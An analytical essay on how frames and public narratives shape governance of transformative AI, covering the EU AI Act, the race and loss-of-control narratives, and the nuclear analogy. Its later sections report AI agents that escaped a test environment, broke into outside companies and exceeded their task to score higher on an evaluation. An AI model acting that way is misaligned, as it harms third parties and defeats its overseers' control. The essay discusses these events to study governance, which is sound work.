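# How shared frameworks and public narratives shape the governance of transformative AI

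## What frames, narratives and moral frameworks are, and how they could change a decision

The governance of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the laws, standards, treaties and company rules that determine who may build and use AI systems, and on what conditions. The people who write those rules draw on technical facts and also on some account of what AI is, whom it threatens or benefits, and who ought to act. They pick up much of that account from colleagues, companies, researchers, newspapers and films. Scholars study such accounts under several names, including frames, narratives, sociotechnical imaginaries and moral frameworks. They disagree about whether the accounts change what governments and companies do or only justify decisions that have other causes.

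The disagreement matters most for transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects on society would be at least as large as those of the industrial revolution. The term goes back to *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 post by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy about the kind of AI it was concerned with. Open Philanthropy later reported that most readers took the definition to mean something much smaller, perhaps because they had heard so much talk of a "4th industrial revolution". It responded with a chart of six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, which shows a far larger change after the first industrial revolution than from the Black Death or the two world wars.

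Specialists have used the term loosely too. In *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found that some writers applied it to change on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, while others kept it for upheavals like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. AI that outperforms people in a wide range of jobs, or makes major contributions to science, looks like a candidate for change on the scale of the industrial revolution, but *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says it is "far from obvious" what it would mean for such advances to cause change that large.

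### Four concepts and a sentence to try them on

A frame selects some aspects of a perceived reality and makes them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. This definition comes from *Framing* (Entman, 1993), the usual starting point. Entman wrote it to bring order to a word that scholars were using casually. Communicators can use a frame to define a problem, diagnose its causes, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. A single sentence can do several of these, and a text need not do all four. Entman's example is the Cold War frame in American foreign news, which presented civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the judgement, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

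What a frame leaves out may matter as much as what it includes. Entman observed that before the 1991 Gulf War, American elites argued over whether to go to war at once or to try sanctions first, with war likely later. No prominent figure argued for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so journalists did not treat it as news, the public heard little about it, and politicians felt no pressure to consider it.

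A public narrative is a widely told story about AI with actors, a sequence of events and an expected ending. *A Brief Introduction to the Narrative Policy Framework* (Jones, McBeth and Shanahan, 2022) divides a policy story into a setting, characters (typically victims, villains and heroes), a plot that connects them, and a moral, which is usually a policy solution or a call to action. A frame doesn't need a plot. *Bounded Stories* (Shanahan, Raile and colleagues, 2018) treats a frame as a boundary that can contain several stories. For example, someone who sees same-sex marriage as a question of morality may tell a story that ends in prohibition, because God has laid down an order, or one that ends in permission, because the golden rule demands it. Knowing which frame a lawmaker has adopted is therefore not enough to know which policy they want.

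Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the sociotechnical imaginary in 2009, in work on national science and technology projects. In 2015 Jasanoff defined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures", reached through science and technology (quoted in Richter, Katzenbach and Schäfer, *Imaginaries of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *Shaping the future* (Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, 2025), a review of 306 articles, recounts that this revision also widened the concept beyond nation-states to corporations, social movements and professional societies. An imaginary is vaguer than a policy frame. *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, from the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society, describes imaginaries as less explicit, less tied to one issue and less politically accountable. But imaginaries have budgets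 and institutions behind them, and a frame may have neither. The difference shows up in comparisons between countries. *Imaginaries of Artificial Intelligence* cites research by Bareis and Katzenbach, who found that AI narratives were remarkably similar in the United States, China, France and Germany, but AI imaginaries were strikingly different.

A moral framework is a set of values and principles that people use to judge which uses and outcomes of AI are acceptable. UNESCO's member states adopted a detailed example, the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), in November 2021. It combines values, principles and actions, is guided by human dignity, well-being and the prevention of harm, and is meant to give societies a basis for accepting or rejecting AI technologies.

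A health minister might say, "AI will bring a specialist's diagnosis to every village clinic, unless careless companies sell it before anyone has checked it, so my ministry must test it first." In this frame, unchecked software is the problem, companies are the cause, "careless" is the judgement and testing is the remedy. The frame leaves out the cost of the software and the shortage of village doctors. The sentence is also a small narrative, with villagers as possible victims, companies as villains, the ministry as hero and the moral that the ministry must test the software first. Specialist diagnosis in every village clinic is a vision of a desirable future. One minister's vision is not an imaginary, but it would become one if health services, firms and the public came to share it and the state began to pay for it.

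The moral framework is whatever principles lead the minister to think that selling first and checking later is wrong, and the minister's sentence doesn't state them. A listener who ranked access to care above avoiding harm could believe every factual claim in the sentence and still want clinics to start using the software right away.

### From a story to a rule

An institutional safeguard is a rule or body with a named duty, someone who checks that the duty is met, and a consequence for breach. In civil aviation, for example, the manufacturer of a new airliner must show that the design meets published airworthiness standards. A public authority, in the United States the Federal Aviation Administration, reviews the evidence. If the authority withholds its certificate, airlines cannot put the aircraft into service, and if faults appear later, it can ground the fleet. A safeguard that lacks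 any of these parts is weaker. A voluntary commitment, which is a public promise that no law compels a company to keep, may state the duty in great detail and still lack a consequence for breach. UNESCO's Recommendation asks states to apply its provisions "on a voluntary basis", so any compulsion has to come from the laws those states pass.

At least five steps lie between a narrative about AI and a safeguard. The legal scholar Claire Boine's history of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 can illustrate them. Her *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (2026) traces parts of the Act to its drafters' beliefs about AI.

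1. Attention. People with power come to think a matter worth their time. From about 2016 the press reported a run of failures, including an Amazon recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's" and a Dutch fraud-detection system that wrongly flagged thousands of families as benefit cheats. Studies of media coverage and polls on public concern bear on this step.

2. Definition of the problem. European officials understood the trouble as discrimination, opacity and the denial of individual rights when software makes or influences decisions about people. Survey experiments, in which researchers give comparable groups different descriptions of the same issue, test whether a frame can shift an understanding of this sort.

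3. Options considered. With the problem so defined, transparency requirements, impact assessments, human oversight and bans on certain uses looked like the natural remedies. Hearings, consultation papers and successive drafts show which remedies lawmakers had in front of them, and which never came up.

4. Coalition. Enough actors must agree on an option to carry it through. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 caught the negotiators without provisions for general-purpose systems. They turned to researchers who feared catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and who proposed the amount of computation used in training as a trigger for extra duties. Voting records, lobbying disclosures and participants' accounts are the evidence at this point, and they are also where the influence of interests should be easiest to see.

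5. Enforceable text. The Act presumes a systemic risk when a model's training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer. The developer of such a model must assess risks, run adversarial tests, maintain cybersecurity and report incidents to the EU's AI Office. Whether words have become safeguards is a question for statutes, enforcement records and comparisons of earlier pledges with later law.

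The sequence is a simplification. A company can bring a drafted clause to the third step without any public story behind it, and an accident can push a government through the first two steps in a day. The list is still useful for avoiding the common error of treating evidence from one step as evidence about another.

In the best-known framing experiment, which Entman reports, Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the certain option was described as saving 200 people, 72 per cent chose it. When the same option was described as the certain death of 400, 22 per cent chose it. The effect is large, but the experiment measured only answers to a questionnaire. It also compared wordings with identical content, which Shanahan and colleagues call equivalence frames. People who argue about AI mostly use emphasis frames, which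 raise different considerations and so give listeners different information as well as different wording.

A story can also attract attention without having any further effect. In an experiment that Jones and colleagues summarise, Peterson, Zanocco and Smith-Walter gave Americans short stories about COVID-19. Stories of fear were more salient than stories of hope, but neither kind changed how likely people were to follow official health guidelines. Entman gave a similar warning in 1993, that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced the audience.

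### Why AI leaves so much room for interpretation

Stories circulate in every field of policy, but with AI they have more gaps to fill than usual, including the lack of an agreed definition of AI. Boine notes that people use "AI" for both a statistical classifier that screens job applications and a chatbot that simulates emotional intimacy, so lawmakers and researchers often talk past one another. UNESCO declined to offer a single definition, saying it would have to change as the technology did. Artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as competent as humans across cognitive tasks, has no firmer definition. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists definitions based on 100 billion dollars of profit or 10 per cent growth in world output. Richter and colleagues see this vagueness as an opportunity for interested parties to steer public attention in directions that suit them.

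Experts also disagree about how far scaling will take AI. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2020 that the performance of language models improves predictably as developers add data, parameters and computation. Some in the field concluded that scaling would eventually produce human-level AI. Others, as Boine recounts, thought that human-level AI would need new architectures, or that the trend would flatten. Legislators cannot settle this question, but they have to write a law that favours one view or the other, and the compute threshold in the AI Act reflects the view that scale would bring both capability and danger.

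David Collingridge argued in 1980 that while a technology is young, nobody can foresee its social consequences well enough to regulate it properly, and that once the consequences are plain, the technology is too embedded to change easily. Transformative AI makes this problem worse. Open Philanthropy suggests that developments over a few decades could more or less lock in an impact that arrives much later, just as the industrial revolution's effects may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, before most of them were felt. If that is right, people will have to make some of the most important decisions before there is much evidence of harm or benefit, and they will have to rely partly on stories about the future instead.

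Jones and colleagues assume that people's identities and belief systems limit the meanings they can find in an event, and that these meanings do not vary at random. Test results and incident reports also limit the stories a speaker can credibly tell.

### Accompanying, causing and improving policy

Boine calls stories "central drivers" of AI law and policy, and adds that people can choose and improve them. Both claims rest on a more modest one, that certain stories were circulating when certain policies appeared. Writers on AI narratives often move from one of these three claims to another, but each needs its own evidence.

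In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Two months earlier AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, had defeated the world's top-ranked Go player, Ke Jie, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Kai-Fu Lee, a former president of Google China, called the AlphaGo victories China's "Sputnik moment" and suggested that they affected the plan's timing and ambition. A narrative clearly accompanied the policy, but to claim that it caused the policy, one would need some reason to think that the plan would otherwise have come later, been smaller or taken another form. Boine's own account gives a reason for caution, since many governments were issuing AI strategies at about that time, and Canada had published one in March 2017, before Ke Jie lost.

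The compute threshold is better evidence of causation. Identifiable people believed that AI becomes more dangerous as computation increases, and they proposed a rule based on that belief when negotiators needed one. The rule became law. But it is doubtful that their belief improved the Act in every respect, because it drew attention away from harm that comes from a system's design. Companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, generally run on models that need only modest computation, and Boine argues that they may escape the strictest duties even though teenagers have been seriously harmed while using them.

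Calling a policy an improvement also requires a standard of better and worse, which a history of how the law came about cannot provide. Two people may agree entirely on what caused the threshold but disagree on whether to welcome it, because they hold different moral frameworks.

There are four competing views of how shared frameworks and narratives affect the governance of transformative AI. The first is that shared understanding is part of governance, because actors who see a situation the same way can coordinate their response. The second is that governing such a powerful technology requires a common moral framework, or at least agreement on conduct among people whose values differ. The third comes from critics, who argue that words, principles or a focus on distant dangers take the place of enforceable safeguards, often to the advantage of the companies those safeguards would bind. The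 fourth is that interests and events decide policy, and people use narratives to explain it afterwards.

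## The competing public narratives about transformative AI

Four narratives recur in public debate about transformative AI: that humans may lose control of it, that nations are racing to lead in it, that it will spread gradually as earlier technologies did, and that companies are already hurting people with it. They differ on who has to act and how much time is left.

| Narrative | Central claim | Who is responsible | Time horizon | Remedy |
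|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Developers may build AI faster than anyone learns to understand or control it | The leading AI companies, and governments that leave them to compete | Months to a few years | Slow or stop development, or at least create the means to do so |
| Race | The nation that leads in AI will gain economic and military power over the others | National governments, with their companies | The next few years, while the lead is open | Build faster, and deny rivals chips and models |
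| Normal technology | AI may change a great deal, but only as fast as institutions adopt it | The organisations that deploy it, and their regulators | Decades | Ordinary law, monitoring and resilience |
| Present harms | Companies already use AI in ways that injure people with little power | The firms that build, sell and deploy it | Now | Enforceable duties, limits on corporate power, refusal of some systems |

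### Loss of control

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) traces the idea that machines might improve themselves beyond human reach to I. J. Good, who wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in 1966. The idea became a public campaign in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They also called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree, but the leading laboratories carried on.

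The strongest form of the argument depends as much on competition between companies as on the technology. Because developers train an AI system on data, they cannot work out from its code how it will behave in new circumstances. They can test whether it behaves well today, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. If companies then hand AI research over to AI, the systems may improve faster than anyone can check them. A company that sees the danger will still hesitate to slow down alone, because its rivals would overtake it.

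In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies made a version of this argument in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, signed it within a day or so (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories warned that AI might soon improve too fast for people "to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Unlike the signatories of 2023, they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

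According to a count quoted by Mowshowitz, the letter's signatories make up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The letter is therefore good evidence of what many prominent people in the industry will say in public, but weak evidence of what the workforce believes.

The letter's wording also helped it attract signatories. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, objected that the phrase "To realize AI's potential" presents AI as a good thing that needs a little extra care. He also thought the public would take "address emerging risks" to mean today's models breaking out of test environments, while many signatories would have in mind future machines that wipe out humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous, but thought the ambiguity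 was deliberate and correct because it let people sign without endorsing any particular view of the danger.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signed the letter, and in September he asked for more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." The Indian Express summarised his two reasons in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Companies were increasingly using AI to build its successors, and in July a group of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their assigned task. He thought an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. His plan began with outside evaluators working inside each company, with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety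 standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and governments would later seek worldwide coordination.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argued that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The disagreement affects the remedy, because evaluators and extra time may be enough if careful engineering can make the risk very small. Soares and his colleagues at MIRI think only an internationally enforced halt would be enough.

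### The race

The Trump administration set out the race narrative in July 2025 in *America's AI Action Plan*, subtitled *Winning the Race*. The plan argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. An executive order earlier that year, which Oldenburg and Papyshev quote, declared that the United States must "act decisively to retain global leadership in artificial intelligence".

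A careful defender of this view can grant that AI is dangerous but argue that one country's restraint only changes who has the technology first, not whether it exists. A government that falls behind also loses its say over how others use it. By this reasoning, safety rules that delay domestic companies reduce national security, and supporters of those rules need to account for that. President Trump made a similar argument when he rejected Amodei's slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins," as the newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Other governments use this narrative too. Oldenburg and Papyshev found that Russian officials treat AI as a strategic asset and want to avoid depending on Western platforms.

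The narrative of an AI race between nations depends on there being a prize that one nation can win and keep from the others. Milton Mueller, who writes for the Internet Governance Project (2026), doubts that there is one. He argues that the semiconductor supply chain runs through South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and China, cloud services operate largely without regard to borders, and customers choose among American and Chinese models. On his account, private firms are competing for markets, and the benefits cross national borders. This argument is strong for commercial AI but weaker against someone who expects a sudden military advantage, because a country could gain one even if chips and cloud services stayed global.

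### Normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the main alternative to both stories in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't imply that AI is trivial. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building useful products, and adopting those products. Laboratories may invent quickly, but hospitals, courts and factories have to change their habits, contracts and safety procedures before an invention affects many people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades.

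Factory electrification shows the mechanism. Steam engines turned long drive shafts that powered every machine in a building at once. Electric motors could power each machine separately, but the large gains came only after managers redesigned their factory floors (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, *Method, Mind, and Morality*, 2026).

If change comes that slowly, governments have time to learn from accidents and correct course. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning institutions' ability to absorb shocks and recover, along with monitoring, audits and limits on what an AI system may access or change. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted holders, because this concentrates power and leaves everyone exposed if one holder fails. Mueller offers a related narrative, in which AI is one more part of the global digital economy and markets constrain it as they constrain other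 industries.

The weak point is how quickly the AI industry itself has adopted AI. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The loss-of-control story depends only on AI companies using AI for their own research, and that kind of adoption has been fast. The story could still hold even if, as a defender can reply, hospitals adopt software less easily than software companies do.

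### Present harms

The present-harms narrative starts from injuries that have already happened. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had together written a well-known critique of large language models, replied to the 2023 pause letter that the harms of AI are real and present, and result from the acts of people and corporations. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. *Confronting Tech Power* (2023), a report by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, traced the trouble to a small number of companies. It proposed that companies should have to demonstrate that they are not doing harm, so that the public no longer has to discover each harm afterwards.

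This narrative has the best evidence of the four, because its victims can be identified and some have gone to court. Its proponents also predict that each new system will deepen existing inequalities if the same firms keep control of data, computing power and distribution. They can therefore expect AI's effects to be enormous even without superintelligence. A data scientist whom Anthis and colleagues interviewed compared the AI industry to colonial Britain, which bought cheap cotton in India, processed it at home and sold it back, ruining the Indian textile trade.

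This narrative includes a remedy that the others do not, which is deciding not to build a harmful system. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded, treats that decision as a legitimate result of research. Amodei wants to build the technology more slowly, and Narayanan and Kapoor want institutions to adapt to it, but DAIR's researchers also ask whether a particular system should exist at all.

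### How researchers map the stories

Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three manifestos: MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), and DAIR's statement of its research philosophy (2022). For each text, they examined its vision of the future, its social values, the role of science, and whether people can still change the outcome.

Researchers who compared these narratives found that MIRI expects a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals to destroy humanity. MIRI values survival, looks to coordinated governments, and fears that AI will take over science. Andreessen expects abundance and values growth. He trusts entrepreneurs and markets, regards regulators as obstacles, and believes science drives moral as well as material progress. DAIR wants technology that serves marginalised communities. It values solidarity, wants affected communities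 to help design research and be paid for it, and insists that science is always political.

Oldenburg and Papyshev's main conclusion is that all three groups are deterministic, because each describes a future that is fixed unless people adopt the group's remedy. They recommend that governments test policies on a small scale and revise them as evidence comes in.

The word "deterministic" seems too strong for what Oldenburg and Papyshev found. A doctor who tells a patient to stop smoking or die early is making a conditional forecast, made because the patient can choose. MIRI's authors believe that governments can still stop superintelligence, and DAIR's researchers explicitly reject inevitability. All three groups do accept only a few ways out, and it is fair to criticize a manifesto for that. The study's design also made a finding of determinism likely, since Oldenburg and Papyshev set out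 to investigate how the groups "construct AI's future as inevitable".

Reading three texts has other limits. People write manifestos to rally supporters, so manifestos tend to be purer than the opinions of the people who sign or share them. One document per group cannot show how much its members disagree with each other, as Soares and Amodei do. It also cannot show how many people believe a story or whether any official acted on it. Oldenburg and Papyshev see similar assumptions in the policies of several governments but acknowledge that they do not know how the ideas got there.

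Anthis and colleagues used news and social media rather than manifestos. They collected 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and about 1.39 million posts from verified Twitter accounts. Software grouped words that appear in similar contexts, such as "take over", "destroy" and "wipe out", which fell under a topic the researchers labelled existential risk. They also discussed such topics in 57 interviews with people who work in AI. They held 30 interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and thirteen people took part in both rounds.

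Three debates ran through the material. The first, about method, was whether engineers should design AI from explicit rules or let abilities emerge from data and scale. The second, about mind, was where AI falls between a tool and something like a coworker. The third, about morality, was mostly whether to slow AI down or speed it up. Interviewees who took up moral questions tended to stress either benefits or risks and seldom weighed the two together. One said he switched off completely whenever he heard the word "catastrophic".

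The four narratives seem to lose much of their detail in ordinary conversation. Someone worried about racial bias and someone worried about extinction both end up on the "slow down" side, although they would write very different laws. Anthis and colleagues warn that audiences can also drop the remedy from a message. Investors may hear "Superintelligence is coming, so regulate" as "superintelligence is coming", and speed up what the speaker hoped to slow. Their example is Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of slowing AI down, with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. A single remark by a founder is weak evidence for a general rule, and the study was not designed to measure causes. The researchers found their interviewees through LinkedIn events, and all were English-speaking professionals, half of them in the United States.

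The number of narratives also depends on who is classifying them. According to Anthis and colleagues, Gilardi and colleagues divided them into existential risk, effective accelerationism, immediate societal risks and balanced risks. Neither that list nor Oldenburg and Papyshev's has a separate category for normal technology, and both treat the race between nations as part of a broader enthusiasm for acceleration. Andreessen argues mainly against stagnation and regulation, whereas in the race narrative the enemy is a foreign state. A government that believed only the race narrative might well subsidise, direct or even nationalise AI companies, which Andreessen would presumably strongly oppose.

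### The nuclear analogy

People often make sense of a new technology by comparing it with an older one, and for AI that is very often nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. According to these works, both technologies grew out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, can shift the balance of power between states, and could cause harm on a global scale.

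Other features of nuclear weapons don't carry over to AI. A nuclear weapon is a specific device, while AI is a general-purpose technology. States controlled nuclear research from early on, but private companies lead in AI. Software is hard to see, changes quickly and is easy to copy. Governments saw the destruction of Hiroshima in 1945, but they still disagree about what AI might do.

Computer chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. They are physical, and the advanced ones come from a concentrated supply chain, so several writers propose controlling them much as inspectors control fissile material. The parallel is limited because chips emit no radiation, which makes them harder to detect. Also, once somebody releases the weights of a trained model (the numbers that encode what it has learned), other people can run it without repeating the training.

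Writers who compare AI to nuclear technology recommend different institutions, depending largely on which part of nuclear history they have in mind. Some look to the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities, and propose similar control over advanced AI. This fits the loss-of-control story. Others draw on Cold War deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, suggest that states could deter one another from rushing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the computing facilities it would require. This proposal belongs to the race story, although it aims to prevent anyone from winning. A third group draws on the regulation of nuclear power stations, and recommends a national regulator, incident reports, liability for operators, and a requirement that developers show risks are below a set threshold before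 they proceed. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of that list. The nuclear analogy is least useful to someone concerned about a biased hiring tool.

The most popular borrowed idea is an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Most analyses that Hatz reviewed stress the model's limits. The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules, and software would be harder to monitor than uranium.

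Hatz argues that comparing AI to nuclear weapons is useful even where the comparison fails, because it provides a vocabulary for strategy, makes bold proposals easier to discuss, and helps people avoid past mistakes. For example, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, so a plan that locks in one country's lead in AI may be rejected for the same reason. This is a good defence of the analogy as scholars use it, but the public version is often cruder. Hatz notes that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, while popular writers keep calling it one.

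### One incident, four readings

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped a sealed test environment, gone online and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) described the break-ins as an autonomous effort to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Nobody disputes that outline, but people interpret it through different narratives.

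People who fear a loss of control think the agents pursued a goal through means their developers had tried to rule out, and they expect the next agents to be more capable. Amodei warned that misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to twelve months. The lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called the behaviour of recent AI agents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, which the New York State Assembly published in September 2026. This reading supports placing independent evaluators inside the companies and giving an authority the power to halt training when the evaluators find a system its developers cannot contain.

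Someone who thinks mainly about the AI race would notice how effective the agents were. If an American system can break into companies by accident, a rival state could do it on purpose. This person would want tight security around model weights, government tests of what new models can do in a cyberattack, and early access for those who defend important networks. They would see a general slowdown as a mistake because it would leave the defenders with weaker tools.

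On the normal-technology reading, a company ran a dangerous test in a badly sealed room. Alberto mentions this possibility, "good old-fashioned industry-wide negligence", alongside the more dramatic one that the technology is uncontrollable. Engineers in other industries know how to deal with negligence, and would require containment standards for such tests, compulsory incident reports and an investigation whose findings every laboratory receives.

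A critic who starts from present harms would ask who had agreed to bear the risk. OpenAI chose to run the test, and outside companies suffered the break-ins. Saying that the agents "went rogue" blames the software and draws attention away from the company. The safeguards in this view are liability and a duty on the developer to prove that a test is safe for outsiders before it begins. The AI professionals whom Anthis and colleagues interviewed struggled with the question of responsibility. One insisted that the bad guy is never the AI, only "the person who gave the order". In July nobody had ordered the break-ins, so a rule that holds the company responsible regardless of intent would be more useful here than a search for the guilty person.

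These safeguards are mostly compatible, and a legislature could adopt containment standards, incident reports and liability together. The real conflict is over pace, and some facts bear on it. If ordinary security measures would have stopped the agents, the negligence reading becomes more plausible. If the agents kept defeating competent measures, or the same behaviour returned after the company fixed the known faults, it becomes much harder to call this a normal engineering problem.

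### Holding two narratives at once

Mueller argues that the loss-of-control and race narratives have dominated AI policy for about four years, and that many of the big players want to believe both even though the two narratives have implications that are "in direct conflict". He cites a US executive order of June 2026 that praised light regulation but also arranged for officials to examine new models before release. He criticizes Anthropic most, and finds it hard to imagine "a more incoherent policy stance" than the company's. Its leaders signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which calls for an international effort that could hardly succeed without China, but they also want to deny China advanced chips.

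The two narratives can both be true. AI could be hard to control and could also give great power to whoever leads in it. People can also believe that a race is under way without wanting their own side to go faster. *Pacing the Frontier* uses the race as a premise, stating that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. An OpenAI signatory described the world as locked in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

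The remedies conflict because a company cannot both speed up and slow down the same work. Amodei has tried to avoid this conflict for some time. Semafor reported that in a January 2026 essay he urged democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies yet carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. By September he wanted companies in democracies to slow down while export controls and protection against model theft kept China from overtaking them. Under this plan, a lead over China allows these companies to be careful.

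That position is coherent, but it depends on the lead being large enough to leave time for safety work. Alberto thinks China is far behind, whereas Mueller points to a run of strong Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, and to private warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI executives that the gap is closing. Nuclear history offers some evidence both ways. Work by Stafford and colleagues, which Hatz reviews, suggests that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, which favours keeping a lead. Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project suggests that key ideas leak even under very tight security, so rivals stay close behind and the leader has little time for safety work.

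Amodei's proposal would also eventually need China's cooperation, after years of holding China back. China's early response was hostile. Alberto reports that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". The Soviet Union had made much the same objection to the Baruch Plan. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the later nuclear non-proliferation treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a shared interest in limits. If the same holds for AI, measures that preserve the American lead could delay the agreement that the lead was meant to allow time for.

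Anthropic's strategy is to build at the frontier and show by example that responsible practices can succeed commercially, so that competitors copy them. Mowshowitz accepts that competitors copy some of these practices, but thinks they also copy Anthropic's speed.

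## The case that shared understanding is part of governance

Anthropic hopes that its competitors will copy its safety practices. That hope makes sense only if AI companies share some idea of what a responsible developer does and each expects the others to care about it. Some scholars argue that ideas and expectations like these are already a form of governance. Companies and officials act on them before anyone passes a law, and the same ideas and expectations affect how well a law works afterwards.

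Sheila Jasanoff wrote in 2016 that technological choices "distribute benefits and burdens, and channel power" (quoted in Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues, *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, 2021). In her account, people choose technologies in pursuit of a future they hope for, and their hopes change as they get used to what they have built. A government's vision of AI is therefore part of how it governs, because officials use the vision to decide what to fund and build. An earlier paper by Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, cited in Bareis and Katzenbach's *Talking AI into Being* (2021), connected lasting imaginaries with "active exercises of state power", such as setting priorities and paying for infrastructure.

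Boine goes further and says that "narrative choice is a form of governance". She argues that when lawmakers have to regulate something so poorly defined, some story will always fill the gap. Earlier scholars made narrower claims. The political scientist Peter Haas wrote in 1992 about experts who advise governments, and Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink wrote in 1998 about how norms spread between states. Together, these writers describe four ways shared understanding could govern: it can settle what officials regard as the problem, which legal category they use, what rivals expect of one another, and whose authority people accept.

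### What counts as the problem

In *Introduction*, which opened a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, Haas (1992) asked how governments work out what they want when they don't understand an issue. He accepted that states pursue power or wealth, as many theories of international politics assume, but thought this left them a great deal of latitude. A minister who hears that the chemicals in refrigerators may threaten the ozone layer can't deduce from the national interest alone whether to ban them.

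Governments in that position turn to specialists. Haas called a network of specialists an epistemic community if its members have recognised expertise and share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging what counts as knowledge, and a practical policy aim. They can come from different disciplines. They interpret for officials how a process works and what will probably follow from acting on it. Their influence grows when they take posts in ministries and international secretariats, and the cooperation they set up may then outlast the balance of power that first made it possible.

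Adler (1992) studied arms control between the US and the Soviet Union, a case that people who worry about an AI race often have in mind. The US government based its negotiations on the ideas of American arms control experts, and those ideas became the starting point for the agreement to limit anti-ballistic missiles. Adler describes the experts as several factions that shared common ground against their rivals, which suggests that a community can be influential without being very coherent.

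The AI safety researchers who advised the European Union fit much of Haas's definition. As Boine describes them, they wanted to prevent a catastrophe, believed that more computation would bring more capability and more danger, and favoured testing and monitoring the most capable models. They fit the part about standards of knowledge less well, because other experts did not accept their reading of the scaling results. Competing researchers, who studied algorithmic discrimination, had at least as good a claim to expertise and described a different problem. Haas's theory works best when one community prevails, because when there are two, politicians choose their experts as well as learn from them.

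Officials can also settle what the problem is before they consult any expert. Ulnicane and colleagues point out that governments could have treated AI as one tool among several in their health or climate policies, but wrote strategies devoted to AI instead. A health ministry might ask whether software is the best way to shorten waiting lists, whereas officials writing an AI strategy have largely assumed that it is.

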